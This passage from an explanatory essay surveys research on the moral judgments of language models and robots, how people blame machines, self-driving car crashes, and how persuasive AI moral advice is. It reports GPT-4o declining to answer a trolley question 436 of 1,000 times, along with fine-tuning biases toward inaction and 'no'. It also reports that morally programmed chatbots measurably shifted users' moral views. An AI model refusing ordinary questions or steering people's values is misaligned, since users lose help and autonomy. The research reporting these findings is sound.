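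Even the simplest case gives mixed results. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (May 2026), all five leading models tested judged it permissible to pull the lever in Switch. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (March 2026), researchers put a trolley problem to one older model, GPT-4o, 1,000 times. It answered yes 303 times and no 207 times, declined to answer 436 times, and discussed the case without choosing the other 54 times. Two of the yes-or-no answers picked at random would contradict each other almost half the time.

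*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on Moral Machine scenes. The models broadly shared people's preferences for humans over pets and for saving more lives, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in other ways. The models also tended to be more uncompromising than people. If people spare the larger group somewhat more often, a model might spare it nearly every time.

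Two years later, Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 versions of models from families that included GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. He described each model by nine numbers, one for the effect of each Moral Machine factor on its choices, and measured how far these were from the human averages. Larger models were closer. The distance was roughly proportional to the number of adjustable values in the model raised to the power of −0.10. A model ten times as large would be about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller ones.

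The distance measures only agreement with the website's visitors, though Takemoto calls closer agreement more reliable moral judgement. A model that treated rich and poor victims equally would score worse than one that shared the visitors' preference for high status. Preferences also differ by region, so a model could move closer to the average but further from the opinions of people in a particular country.

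Such tests also may not measure stable preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Takemoto's 2026 study took its prompts from his earlier work, so its results could partly reflect the format of the prompts. Format would not easily explain why larger models' answers came closer to people's, unless larger models are also less sensitive to it.

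Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found two more specific biases. According to the news site 404 Media, they tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. Their first study compared models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 people. When following a moral rule conflicted with producing the best outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. People have this omission bias too, so the models seem to have inherited and strengthened it.

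The second bias was a tendency to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. All the models except GPT-4o showed it, but the human participants did not, so it does not seem to come from people. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave an important call to help a flatmate in trouble and when asked whether to stay on the call. On questions with one right answer, a model that always answered "no" to both wordings would be wrong half the time. PsyPost reports that the models also showed both biases in more realistic everyday dilemmas, while the people did not.

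Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without fine-tuning, and concluded that both biases probably came from fine-tuning the models as chatbots. If so, better training text would not be enough to remove the biases. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. All five models in the May 2026 study preferred acting to doing nothing in Switch, but that case is a weak test of omission bias because most people also prefer to act in it.

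Some tendencies that models inherit from people are harder to call errors. People often blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same crash. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, found the same pattern in GPT-4, in answers collected in 2023. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 rated the blame at 9.0 for an automated driving system and its manufacturer, and 8.3 for a human driver. GPT-3.5 made no such distinction in that experiment. Chu and colleagues leave open whether the harsher standard for machines is a prejudice or a reasonable demand on a new technology.

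### Drawing lots for a kidney

Language models can also differ from people without contradicting themselves. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models read about two patients who needed the same kidney, and could give it to either one or leave the choice to chance. One patient had harmed his own health, for example by drinking heavily, and had since stopped.

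In an earlier study with human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient who had not harmed his health, 3.2% gave it to the other, and the rest chose a random draw. Most of the models chose the draw nearly every time. Models with extended reasoning favoured the first patient 9.4% of the time, and those without it 24.7%. The two main exceptions were Llama-4-Scout, which almost always favoured the first patient, and GPT-5.4-mini, which came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to the second patient in about a fifth of trials.

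In a related test, the models held patients about as responsible for their own harmful behaviour as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5, but considered it much less fair to decide on that basis. Their preference for the draw therefore did not come from thinking the second patient blameless. What the second patient could have known also affected the models' choices more than people's. Models without extended reasoning favoured the first patient 37.4% of the time if the second had known the risks and 12.6% if he had no easy way to find out, while people's choices barely changed.

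If two patients differed only in how much they had drunk, the algorithm for Freedman and colleagues' exchange would give the lighter drinker priority in every tie. But most of these language models would draw lots, as Taurek would. This difference does not prove that either approach is mistaken, and Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on whether a patient's past behaviour should count. Still, a hospital that used a language model for advice would be adopting a policy that most of the people surveyed did not choose.

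The models' preference for chance also depends on the case. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that models rarely chose to flip a coin between kidney patients, even when they could, while people were more often undecided. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to their scenario, in which the two patients were identical apart from the behaviour that the models declined to count. On that account, a model draws lots when it finds nothing else to separate the patients. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, fine-tuning on a small number of human choices often brought models closer to people in whom they chose and how often they were undecided. This makes a model's priorities easy to change and gives considerable power to whoever selects the examples.

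### Options nobody offered

Nearly all of these tests fix the options in advance, but in a real emergency the best decision may be one that nobody has suggested. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something important from both sides, and the other changed the terms of the problem, for example by bringing in somebody the original options had ignored. The researchers put the dilemmas to people and to 15 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. People and models both often preferred the compromise to either original option.

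People chose one of the added options about as often when a person had written them (60.4%) as when GPT-5 had (62.2%). The models chose one 41.0% of the time when a person had written them and 82.0% when GPT-5 had. The gap was nearly as large for the other models as for GPT-5, so a model's preference for its own work does not fully explain it. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which could account for some of the gap. But the gap is large enough to be a concern if one language model writes the options and another chooses among them, because both may favor the same options for reasons that people do not share.

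Choi and colleagues also asked models to write alternatives. Judges generally preferred those from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B to those written by people, but better-constructed alternatives tended to be less practical. That is a serious drawback for a dispatcher, who needs an option that will work within minutes. In dilemmas about safety, where somebody had asked for advice, neither the models' alternatives nor people's were popular.

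These experiments test whether a model can recognise a third option or produce one on request, but not whether it would look for one unprompted, as the railway manager did when he asked about sending an engine after the runaway cars.

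## How people judge a machine's choice

People may disapprove of a machine's choice even when a good doctor would make the same one, because many think that no machine should be choosing. Bigman and Gray tested this objection in nine studies of people in the United States and Canada (*People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, 2018). In several studies, participants read about a child called Jason, who has been hit by a car and will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor called Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp has to decide whether to operate.

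### Whether machines should choose at all

On a scale from 1 to 5, one group of participants rated how acceptable it was for the human to make such a decision, and another group rated how acceptable it was for the machine to do so.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Jason's operation, after which he dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
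| Jason's operation, after which he recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

Participants preferred Dr Jones to HealthComp even when both made the same decision and Jason recovered, so people cannot have objected to the machines only because they expected them to choose badly.

Bigman and Gray think that much of the objection comes from how people see a machine's mind. They distinguish agency (the ability to think and plan) from experience (the ability to feel). In the study where Jason dies, participants gave HealthComp 2.31 out of 5 for agency and 1.12 for experience, while Dr Jones got about 4 for both. These differences statistically accounted for the preference for the doctor, but for only part of the preference for a human in the parole study. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants rated the machine's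 mind and its right to decide in the same sitting, and somebody who disliked the idea of HealthComp could have marked it down on both.

A better test is to change how people see the machine's mind and find out whether they object less. Bigman and Gray played 240 people a recording of HealthComp. Half heard an expressive voice that claimed to have emotions, and the others heard a flat voice that denied having any. People rated the expressive version higher for experience, meaning the ability to feel (1.95 versus 1.14), but they were not significantly more accepting of it as a decision-maker (2.43 versus 2.29). Perhaps some people found an emotional computer creepy, which cancelled any benefit. The test was also weak, because even the expressive HealthComp seemed to have very little feeling.

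More people accepted the machine when it only gave advice. When 100 people could choose who should decide about Jason, 64 chose Dr Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and 4 chose HealthComp.

The third remedy, greater expertise, worked when people chose between the doctor and the machine. When both HealthComp and Dr Jones made good decisions 75% of the time, only 7% of people chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's success rate was 95%, 72% did. But when separate groups rated them, the success rate made no significant difference to the ratings, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75%. A machine that was right 95% of the time scored 2.63, and a doctor who was right 75% of the time scored 2.94.

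The doctor with the lower success rate would make 20 more bad decisions in every hundred. Most people acted on that difference when they had to choose between the two, but ignored it when they only had to say how they felt about one. Hospital patients are usually in the second situation, because they are told that a computer will be involved in their care but aren't shown its record next to their doctor's.

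### Blame in the mine

Whether a machine should make a decision is a separate question from whether it decided well. The human–robot asymmetry is the finding that people sometimes judge the same decision differently when a machine makes it. The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues first reported it in 2015, using a version of Switch set in a coal mine. Either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" sees a runaway train carrying four miners towards a wall. Diverting the train would save them but kill a miner on the side track.

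American participants blamed the repairman more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. They blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing. Later papers disagree about whether people blamed the robot more for doing nothing than for acting. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz's 2016 follow-up) reports that they did, while *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) reports that they blamed it equally for both. On either account, doing nothing reduced the blame for the repairman but not for the robot.

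Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, repeated the comparison in Japan, where they expected people to be more willing to treat robots as moral agents. In their first experiment, 503 Japanese participants rated blame on a slider from 0 to 100. For doing nothing, the robot got 30.4 and the human 22.0. For diverting the train, the robot got 36.3 and the human 38.3.

The second experiment ran in both countries and used a harder case, in which the agent can stop the train by dropping a load of coal onto the track, but a worker will fall with the coal and die. Overall, people again blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing (23.7 against 14.3), and blamed the two about equally for acting. Among the Americans alone, the gap was in the same direction but not significant, and the American sample was smaller.

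These averages leave out people who refused to blame a robot, for example because they thought only its programmers could be at fault. Among those who read about a robot, 25% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese objected to judging it morally. The asymmetry therefore applies to the majority who were willing to judge the robot morally.

The asymmetry also depends on how people picture the robot and how the scenario is worded. When Malle and Scheutz added drawings, they found the asymmetry for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one. Earlier work had found that it could disappear when the text described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of onto the side rail. This framing effect is a reason not to treat the asymmetry in any one study as a fixed fact about how people see machines.

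In other settings, people judge the machine less harshly than the human. In a 2019 study by Malle and colleagues, people judged a human pilot or an artificial intelligence (AI) ordered to launch a missile strike that might kill bystanders. They blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying. They blamed the AI equally for either choice, and less than the pilot for disobeying. Perhaps people think a pilot has a duty to his commanders that a machine lacks. The result does not fit a general prejudice against machines.

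### The robot lifeguard

The mine experiments suggest that people want robots to save the most lives. But the robot that fails to do so in these experiments also does nothing, and people may simply expect a robot to act. A repair robot that stands idle looks broken, whereas most of us would understand if a man froze at the switch.

Sundvall and colleagues removed this ambiguity with a case in which both options are actions. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat on a cold day. All three end up in the water, some distance apart, and a lifeguard has time to rescue either the fisherman or the two motorboaters. They ran seven experiments on versions of this story, with 3,752 people in total, and a public web survey that about 19,000 people answered.

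In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated the rescue on a seven-point scale. They approved of a robot lifeguard about one point more when it saved the innocent fisherman than when it saved the two drunks. For a human lifeguard the difference was 0.31 points, too small to be significant. So people held the robot to a stricter standard, which favored saving the innocent person over saving more lives.

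The web survey asked only about robots, so it can't test the asymmetry, but it shows how much it mattered who was to blame. Visitors gave the robot 6.32 out of 7 for saving the fisherman and 2.94 for saving the drunk motorboaters. When a motor fault caused the crash and nobody was to blame, the ratings were 4.93 and 5.10, so saving two people instead of one raised the rating by only 0.17 points. The number of lives might matter more if the choice were between one and fifty.

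In the original story, the larger group is also the guilty one, so the researchers added a version with one drunk fisherman and two sober motorboaters, where saving the fisherman is the worse choice on both guilt and numbers. Among 912 English speakers, this was the only choice for which people judged the robot significantly more harshly than the human, by 0.69 points. They judged the robot and the human equally for saving two drunk motorboaters over a sober fisherman, so the pattern from the first experiment did not reappear. In a Czech replication with 811 people, participants judged the robot more harshly in both cases, by 0.76 points for saving the drunk fisherman and 0.40 for saving the drunk motorboaters.

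When the researchers made everyone in the story equally innocent or equally drunk, the preference reversed, and people judged the robot better for saving two than for saving one. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm is most prominent in the story. That fits most of their data, but one exception is an experiment with a single drunk motorboater and a single innocent fisherman. Nearly everyone wanted the fisherman saved, but they were no harder on a robot that saved the motorboater than on a human who did. The researchers suggest that people may judge all lifeguards alike when the right choice is obvious, although this experiment also had fewer participants than the later ones.

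Given these results, a lifeguard robot that always saved the larger group would please people in some accidents and anger them in others. A robot that followed public opinion would have to work out who caused the crash before choosing whom to rescue, and it could get that wrong.

### Turning off life support

A different pattern appears in decisions about life support. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people in total. Most of them concerned a man who has been in a coma for five years since a traffic accident and will probably never wake up. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or leaves it on.

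In an experiment with 628 English speakers, approval of turning off the life support was 0.76 points higher on a seven-point scale when the doctor was human than when it was a robot. Approval of leaving it on did not differ significantly. A Czech experiment with 301 people found the same pattern, with a gap of 0.52 points. People in both experiments penalised the robot for turning off the life support even though they thought this was generally the better decision. This is the opposite of what happened to the robot lifeguard.

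People approved less when an AI gave the advice, even if a human made the final decision. In later experiments, one party recommended turning off the life support and another decided whether to do it. In the English version, with 401 people, approval was 0.77 points higher when both parties were human than when an AI made the recommendation and either a human or a robot decided, averaging over those two cases. Across the experiments combined, an AI adviser lowered approval by 0.13 standard deviations compared with a human one.

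This seems to conflict with the finding that 64% of people wanted Dr Jones to have HealthComp's advice. But those people were choosing in advance how to decide on an operation to help a child, while people in the coma experiments were judging a decision to let a man die after it had been made. Someone may like the idea of a doctor consulting a computer and still be uneasy when the computer advises stopping treatment.

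The patient's wishes might also matter. In another experiment, 830 people read about a dying patient who was conscious, could not breathe properly and repeatedly asked for help to die. According to the paper's abstract, the asymmetry disappeared for active euthanasia, but in the detailed results people still preferred the human doctor when he gave a lethal sedative, gave pain relief that risked killing the patient, or never started the respirator. The gap was not significant only when the doctor removed a respirator, and the confidence interval there ran from −0.11 to 0.70 points. That range includes the 0.52 from the Czech experiment, so there may have been a gap in this case too.

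Laakasuo and colleagues registered hypotheses before each experiment, found that none held up consistently, and ask readers to treat the whole series as exploratory. The drop in approval when a machine turns off life support is fairly solid, since it has now appeared in English, Czech and Finnish groups, but the explanations for it are much less certain.

### What might cause the gap

Perceived mind, the best-known explanation, does not account for why people judge machines more harshly for some decisions but not others. If they did so because machines cannot think or feel, they should do so for every decision, but they did not when a robot left the life support on or when an AI refused to fire a missile. The Japanese results also fit this explanation poorly. Japanese participants credited robots with more feeling than Americans did (3.45 against 2.17 out of 10) and with more agency, yet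 the blame gap in Japan was no smaller. Perceived mind may still explain why people object to machines as decision-makers in general, which is the question Bigman and Gray asked.

The gap might instead arise because people assume machines are less competent, in which case telling them that a machine is good at its job should close it. Laakasuo and colleagues tested this with 1,089 people, describing the doctor either as precise and admired by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. People approved less of bad doctors, whether human or robot, so competence clearly matters to them. But the gap between a competent human and a competent robot only shifted from one decision to the other. It was no longer significant for turning off the life support, while a gap of 0.47 points appeared for leaving it on, where the first experiments had found none.

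A related experiment varied how accurate the machine was and whether it could explain its method. Approval was 0.21 points higher for a machine that could, and one that could not had to be about 12 percentage points more accurate to get the same approval. Both effects were tiny. The experiment did not include a human doctor, so it cannot show whether explanations would narrow the gap between humans and machines.

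The remaining explanation is that people expect different things of machines. This could mean that they apply different rules, or the same rules more strictly. Komatsu and colleagues could distinguish these because they asked what was permissible before revealing what the agent did. Japanese participants were more willing to let a robot drop the coal than a human (50.6% against 39.7%), which suggests a different rule. Americans hardly distinguished between them (54.8% against 56.8%). But among people who thought it permissible to act and then learned that the agent had done nothing, both nationalities blamed the robot about 17 points more than the human, so people can apply the same rule to both and still judge the robot more strictly.

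Komatsu and colleagues suggest that this is because people can easily imagine why a human would hold back. They can picture the repairman's horror at killing a man by throwing the switch himself, and they accept that horror as an excuse. A robot's reasons are harder to imagine, so people don't excuse it. This is the most convincing explanation of the mine experiments, and it could also apply to the lifeguard, since a human rescuer might panic or swim to the nearest person. It does not obviously explain the coma case, where the robot did what most people wanted, and no single explanation fits all three cases.

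Meier and colleagues reported in 2025 that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether the agent was a human or a machine. This conflicts less with the findings above than it first appears to, because the effect of having a machine decide is small. In the lifeguard experiment with 912 people, whether the rescued party was guilty or innocent accounted for about 41% of the variation in acceptability that other factors left unexplained. Whether the lifeguard was a human or a robot accounted for less than 1%. In the combined coma data, approval was 0.18 standard deviations lower when a robot decided, and another 0.14 lower if the robot turned off the life support. A small experiment can easily miss differences of this size, and they affect people's judgements much less than what the machine does.

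Nearly all of this evidence comes from short stories about machines that do not exist yet. Participants lost nothing by disapproving, and nobody knows how a family would react to a choice made by a real hospital's software.

### When a driver and a car share the blame

Cars are different, because people have already had to assign blame for real deaths. Many cars on the road divide the driving between a person and a computer, and both can make mistakes in the same crash. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes crashes in which such a car killed a pedestrian. One driver was in control and the other was supposed to step in if necessary. Each could be a human or a machine.

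When a human and a machine shared control of a car and only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. People often blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same crash, but a driverless car has no human driver, the more familiar culprit, to blame instead.

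In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car. The software failed to identify her correctly, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

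In August 2025, a Miami jury found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for the death of Naibel Benavides Leon, a young woman killed by a Tesla six years earlier. The driver had switched on Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.

The manufacturer still received a third of the blame and a large fine, so the tendency to blame the driver in the experiments does not decide every trial. Jurors hear weeks of evidence, while survey participants read a paragraph. But Awad, Levine and colleagues reasonably worried that if the public usually blames the driver whenever the driver did anything wrong, manufacturers will be under less pressure to fix software that also failed. They concluded that safety standards for shared driving may have to come from regulators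 instead of juries.

### How safe a machine has to be

People also disagree about how many mistakes to tolerate from a machine. Most drivers want a self-driving car to be more than just safer than the average driver, because they think they are safer than average themselves. In 1981, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked groups of drivers to compare themselves with the others in their group, and 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes placed themselves in the safer half.

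In *How safe is safe enough?*, which covers three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that many people would not want a self-driving car unless it met an extremely high standard of safety. They traced this demand partly to a dislike of algorithms and partly to this overconfidence, people's belief that they drive better than others. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) estimated from a survey in China that self-driving vehicles would have to be four or five times as safe as human-driven ones before people would tolerate the risk.

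This is only partly vanity, because most drivers can be safer than average. If nine drivers in ten have one crash per million miles and the tenth, who drinks, has eleven, the average is two, and nine in ten are safer than average. Switching to a car exactly as safe as the average driver would double those nine drivers' risk, so they would be right to want a safer one, at least for themselves. But Svenson's drivers were comparing themselves with the median driver, and no more than half of any group can be safer than its median.

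A choice that makes sense for one careful driver can still lead to more deaths overall. In the example, a car with 1.5 crashes per million miles would raise the nine's own crash rates but make the drinker, and everyone he might hit, much safer. If all ten switched, crashes would fall by a quarter. Kalra and Groves modelled the choice for the United States in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for the research organisation RAND. In nearly all their scenarios, allowing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, partly because early use would help the cars improve.

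At least one company's driverless cars now seem to be much safer than the average human driver. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90%. If the 85% is right, the taxis are between six and seven times as safe as human drivers by this measure, which is more than people in the Chinese survey demanded.

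One reason for caution is that Kusano and his colleagues work for Waymo, although a journal reviewed their paper. Another is that serious crashes are rare, which leaves a wide margin of error, and deaths are rarer still. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so one would expect less than one death over 56.7 million miles even with ordinary drivers. The data therefore provide a good deal of evidence about injuries but very little about deaths.

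Statistics like these do not settle how people should judge a particular crash. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. It also said, based on its peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

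A car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if the estimate is right, the child was much better off with the machine driving. But the estimate comes from Waymo's own model, and it concerns only how quickly a driver would brake once the child appeared. An attentive driver might not have been going 17 mph there in the first place.

Within a week, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. The agency noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. In its opening notice, it neither confirmed nor disputed the 14 mph figure.

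A rough calculation suggests that a car with the same brakes and reactions would have stopped in time if it had been going just over 1 mph slower and the child had come out at the same distance. For a given braking force, the distance a car needs to slow down depends on the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes as much distance as stopping completely from about 16 mph, because 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A human driver with slower reactions would have had to be going slower than that to stop in time, but a parent who had just seen children getting out of double-parked cars might well have been driving very slowly.

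## Whether a machine's moral reasons convince

Readers often prefer a language model's moral advice to a person's when they don't know who wrote it. Unlike a robot lifeguard, a language model can give reasons for its choice, and good reasons might win over people who dislike the idea of a machine choosing. The model's advice influences people even when they know a machine wrote it. There is much less evidence that the reasons are what persuades them, or that they explain the model's choice.

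### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested testing whether a machine can think by having a judge exchange written messages with a machine and a person. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version in 2000, in which the judge asks only about morality. Because a machine could fail this test by giving better answers than a person would, they also described a comparative test, in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

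Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected in 2016 that passing such a test shows only that a machine can imitate people successfully. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge, or by reasoning as badly as people often do. Suppose two programs give the same answers about which casualties to treat first. One works from breathing and pulse, and the other copies phrases from paramedics' reports. A judge who sees only the answers cannot tell them apart, but the second program may fail on an injury that isn't in the reports. Arnold and Scheutz preferred verification, which means building a machine so that people can inspect how it reasons and reliably predict what it will do.

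Their objection also applies to the comparative test, because the judge still sees only the answers. But both tests can measure something narrower, which is how readers judge a machine's moral reasons.

### Advice without a label

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of both tests. They asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course, and GPT-4, why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, the researchers used one of the best student answers and GPT-4's first answer.

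The researchers then showed the ten pairs of answers to 286 American adults without mentioning a computer. On average, participants agreed with GPT-4's answer in about two more pairs than with the student's, which would be roughly six to four if nobody was undecided. They also judged the author of GPT-4's answers to be more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous, though not more compassionate. Only seven participants guessed that some of the answers came from a machine.

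When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, participants identified it about 71% of the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, though it passed the comparative one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their quality. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length, and GPT-4's answers were about 25% longer on average. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference for GPT-4's answers to style.

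Students are also fairly weak competition. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

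The raters did not know which advice came from a machine, and they might have struggled to guess. Piers Howe and colleagues had reported in 2023 that people could not tell ChatGPT's advice from that of professional columnists, including Appiah. But GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage. Some of the columns appeared before its training ended, so it could have learned from Appiah's own answers.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, which should have reduced differences in style. In a pilot study, people who compared Appiah's and GPT-4's advice without labels chose GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. Members of the public chose it 59.6% of the time,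 business students 51.3%, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%. Only 11 panel members made the comparison, so their result could easily be due to chance.

These results make it hard to argue that language models write obviously inferior moral advice, but they do not show that the advice is right. Readers of a newspaper column may find advice useful because it is clear or kind, and nobody checked what happened to people who followed it.

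### The same words from a machine

People trust a machine less than a person who gives the same advice. This conclusion comes from four studies with 2,604 participants, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025). In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read about advisers who recommended either the consequentialist or the deontological option in sacrificial dilemmas. Some read that the advisers were human, others that they were machines.

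Participants trusted machine advisers less than human ones, and they trusted both less after consequentialist advice. Medical Economics reported that the preference for advice based on moral rules was especially strong when the case involved direct harm. People also expected machines to favour consequentialist options, so they may trust a machine less even before it recommends anything. Even participants who agreed with a machine's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human adviser.

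This last finding helps explain how people can prefer a machine's advice and still prefer a human adviser. People comparing two texts only have to decide which is better, while those choosing an adviser have to predict advice they have not read yet, perhaps on a question where they could not recognise a mistake. They could therefore admire one answer from a machine and doubt the next without being inconsistent.

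Meincke and colleagues observed both preferences in their main experiment, in which 642 people considered dilemmas from the same column. One group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or a system such as ChatGPT. They chose the machine 27.4% of the time. A second group read both pieces of advice with their sources and found the machine's more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same advice without the sources and found the machine's more useful 53.7% of the time.

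The second and third groups differed only in whether they knew the sources, so knowing them reduced the machine's share of choices by about seven percentage points, from just over half to just under half. The larger rise, from 27.4% to 46.8%, is harder to interpret. Reading good advice may have reduced people's resistance, but the question had also changed from whose advice they wanted to which advice was more useful.

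How a machine presents itself also affects how people judge it. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study that compared a warm chatbot with one that sounded competent. People generally trusted the warm one more when little was at stake. In serious cases they credited the competent one with more moral agency, particularly when it recommended a hard trade-off to prevent worse consequences. A company could make a triage adviser seem more morally capable by changing its tone, without improving its recommendations.

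### How far advice moves people

People can distrust an adviser and still follow its advice. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They showed these answers to people before asking them to judge a trolley case. According to Myers and Everett, the advice changed how acceptable people found the sacrifice in Footbridge. It made no difference whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human adviser. Krügel and colleagues also found that people underestimated how much the advice had influenced them.

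A machine's reasons may matter less to whether its moral advice persuades people than one would expect. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas in which people had to choose between their own interests and someone else's. Advice attributed to a language model was as persuasive as the same advice attributed to a philosopher, although participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy. In a second study, participants first saw a model give either sensible or irrelevant advice. This made no difference to how much its later advice persuaded them.

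In the third study, the model's recommendation came with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons made it no more persuasive than giving none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as nothing in it looks wrong.

That may be slightly too pessimistic. In familiar cases people can supply the obvious reasons themselves, so a recommendation without reasons might remind them of an argument they already accept. But if people mostly defer, a hospital cannot rely on written reasons to protect against bad advice. A doctor who has understood why a model recommends one patient may notice when the same reason does not apply to the next, but one who only found the recommendation plausible probably will not.

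The experiments by Krügel and Landes tested single pieces of advice. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer conversations could change someone's moral outlook. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles and one from utilitarian principles. They measured people's views on 20 dilemmas with process dissociation, which scores concern about outcomes (U) separately from concern about the rule against harm (D).

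In the first experiment, 124 people judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and judged it again. People who had talked to the deontological version had higher D scores than before, and their U scores had not clearly changed. The utilitarian version raised U and left D about the same.

The two groups started out almost identical, but after the conversations they differed by 0.90 standard deviations on D and 0.98 on U. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the deontological group would have a higher D score than a random person from the other group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. By comparison, time pressure and distraction changed people's answers by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on average.

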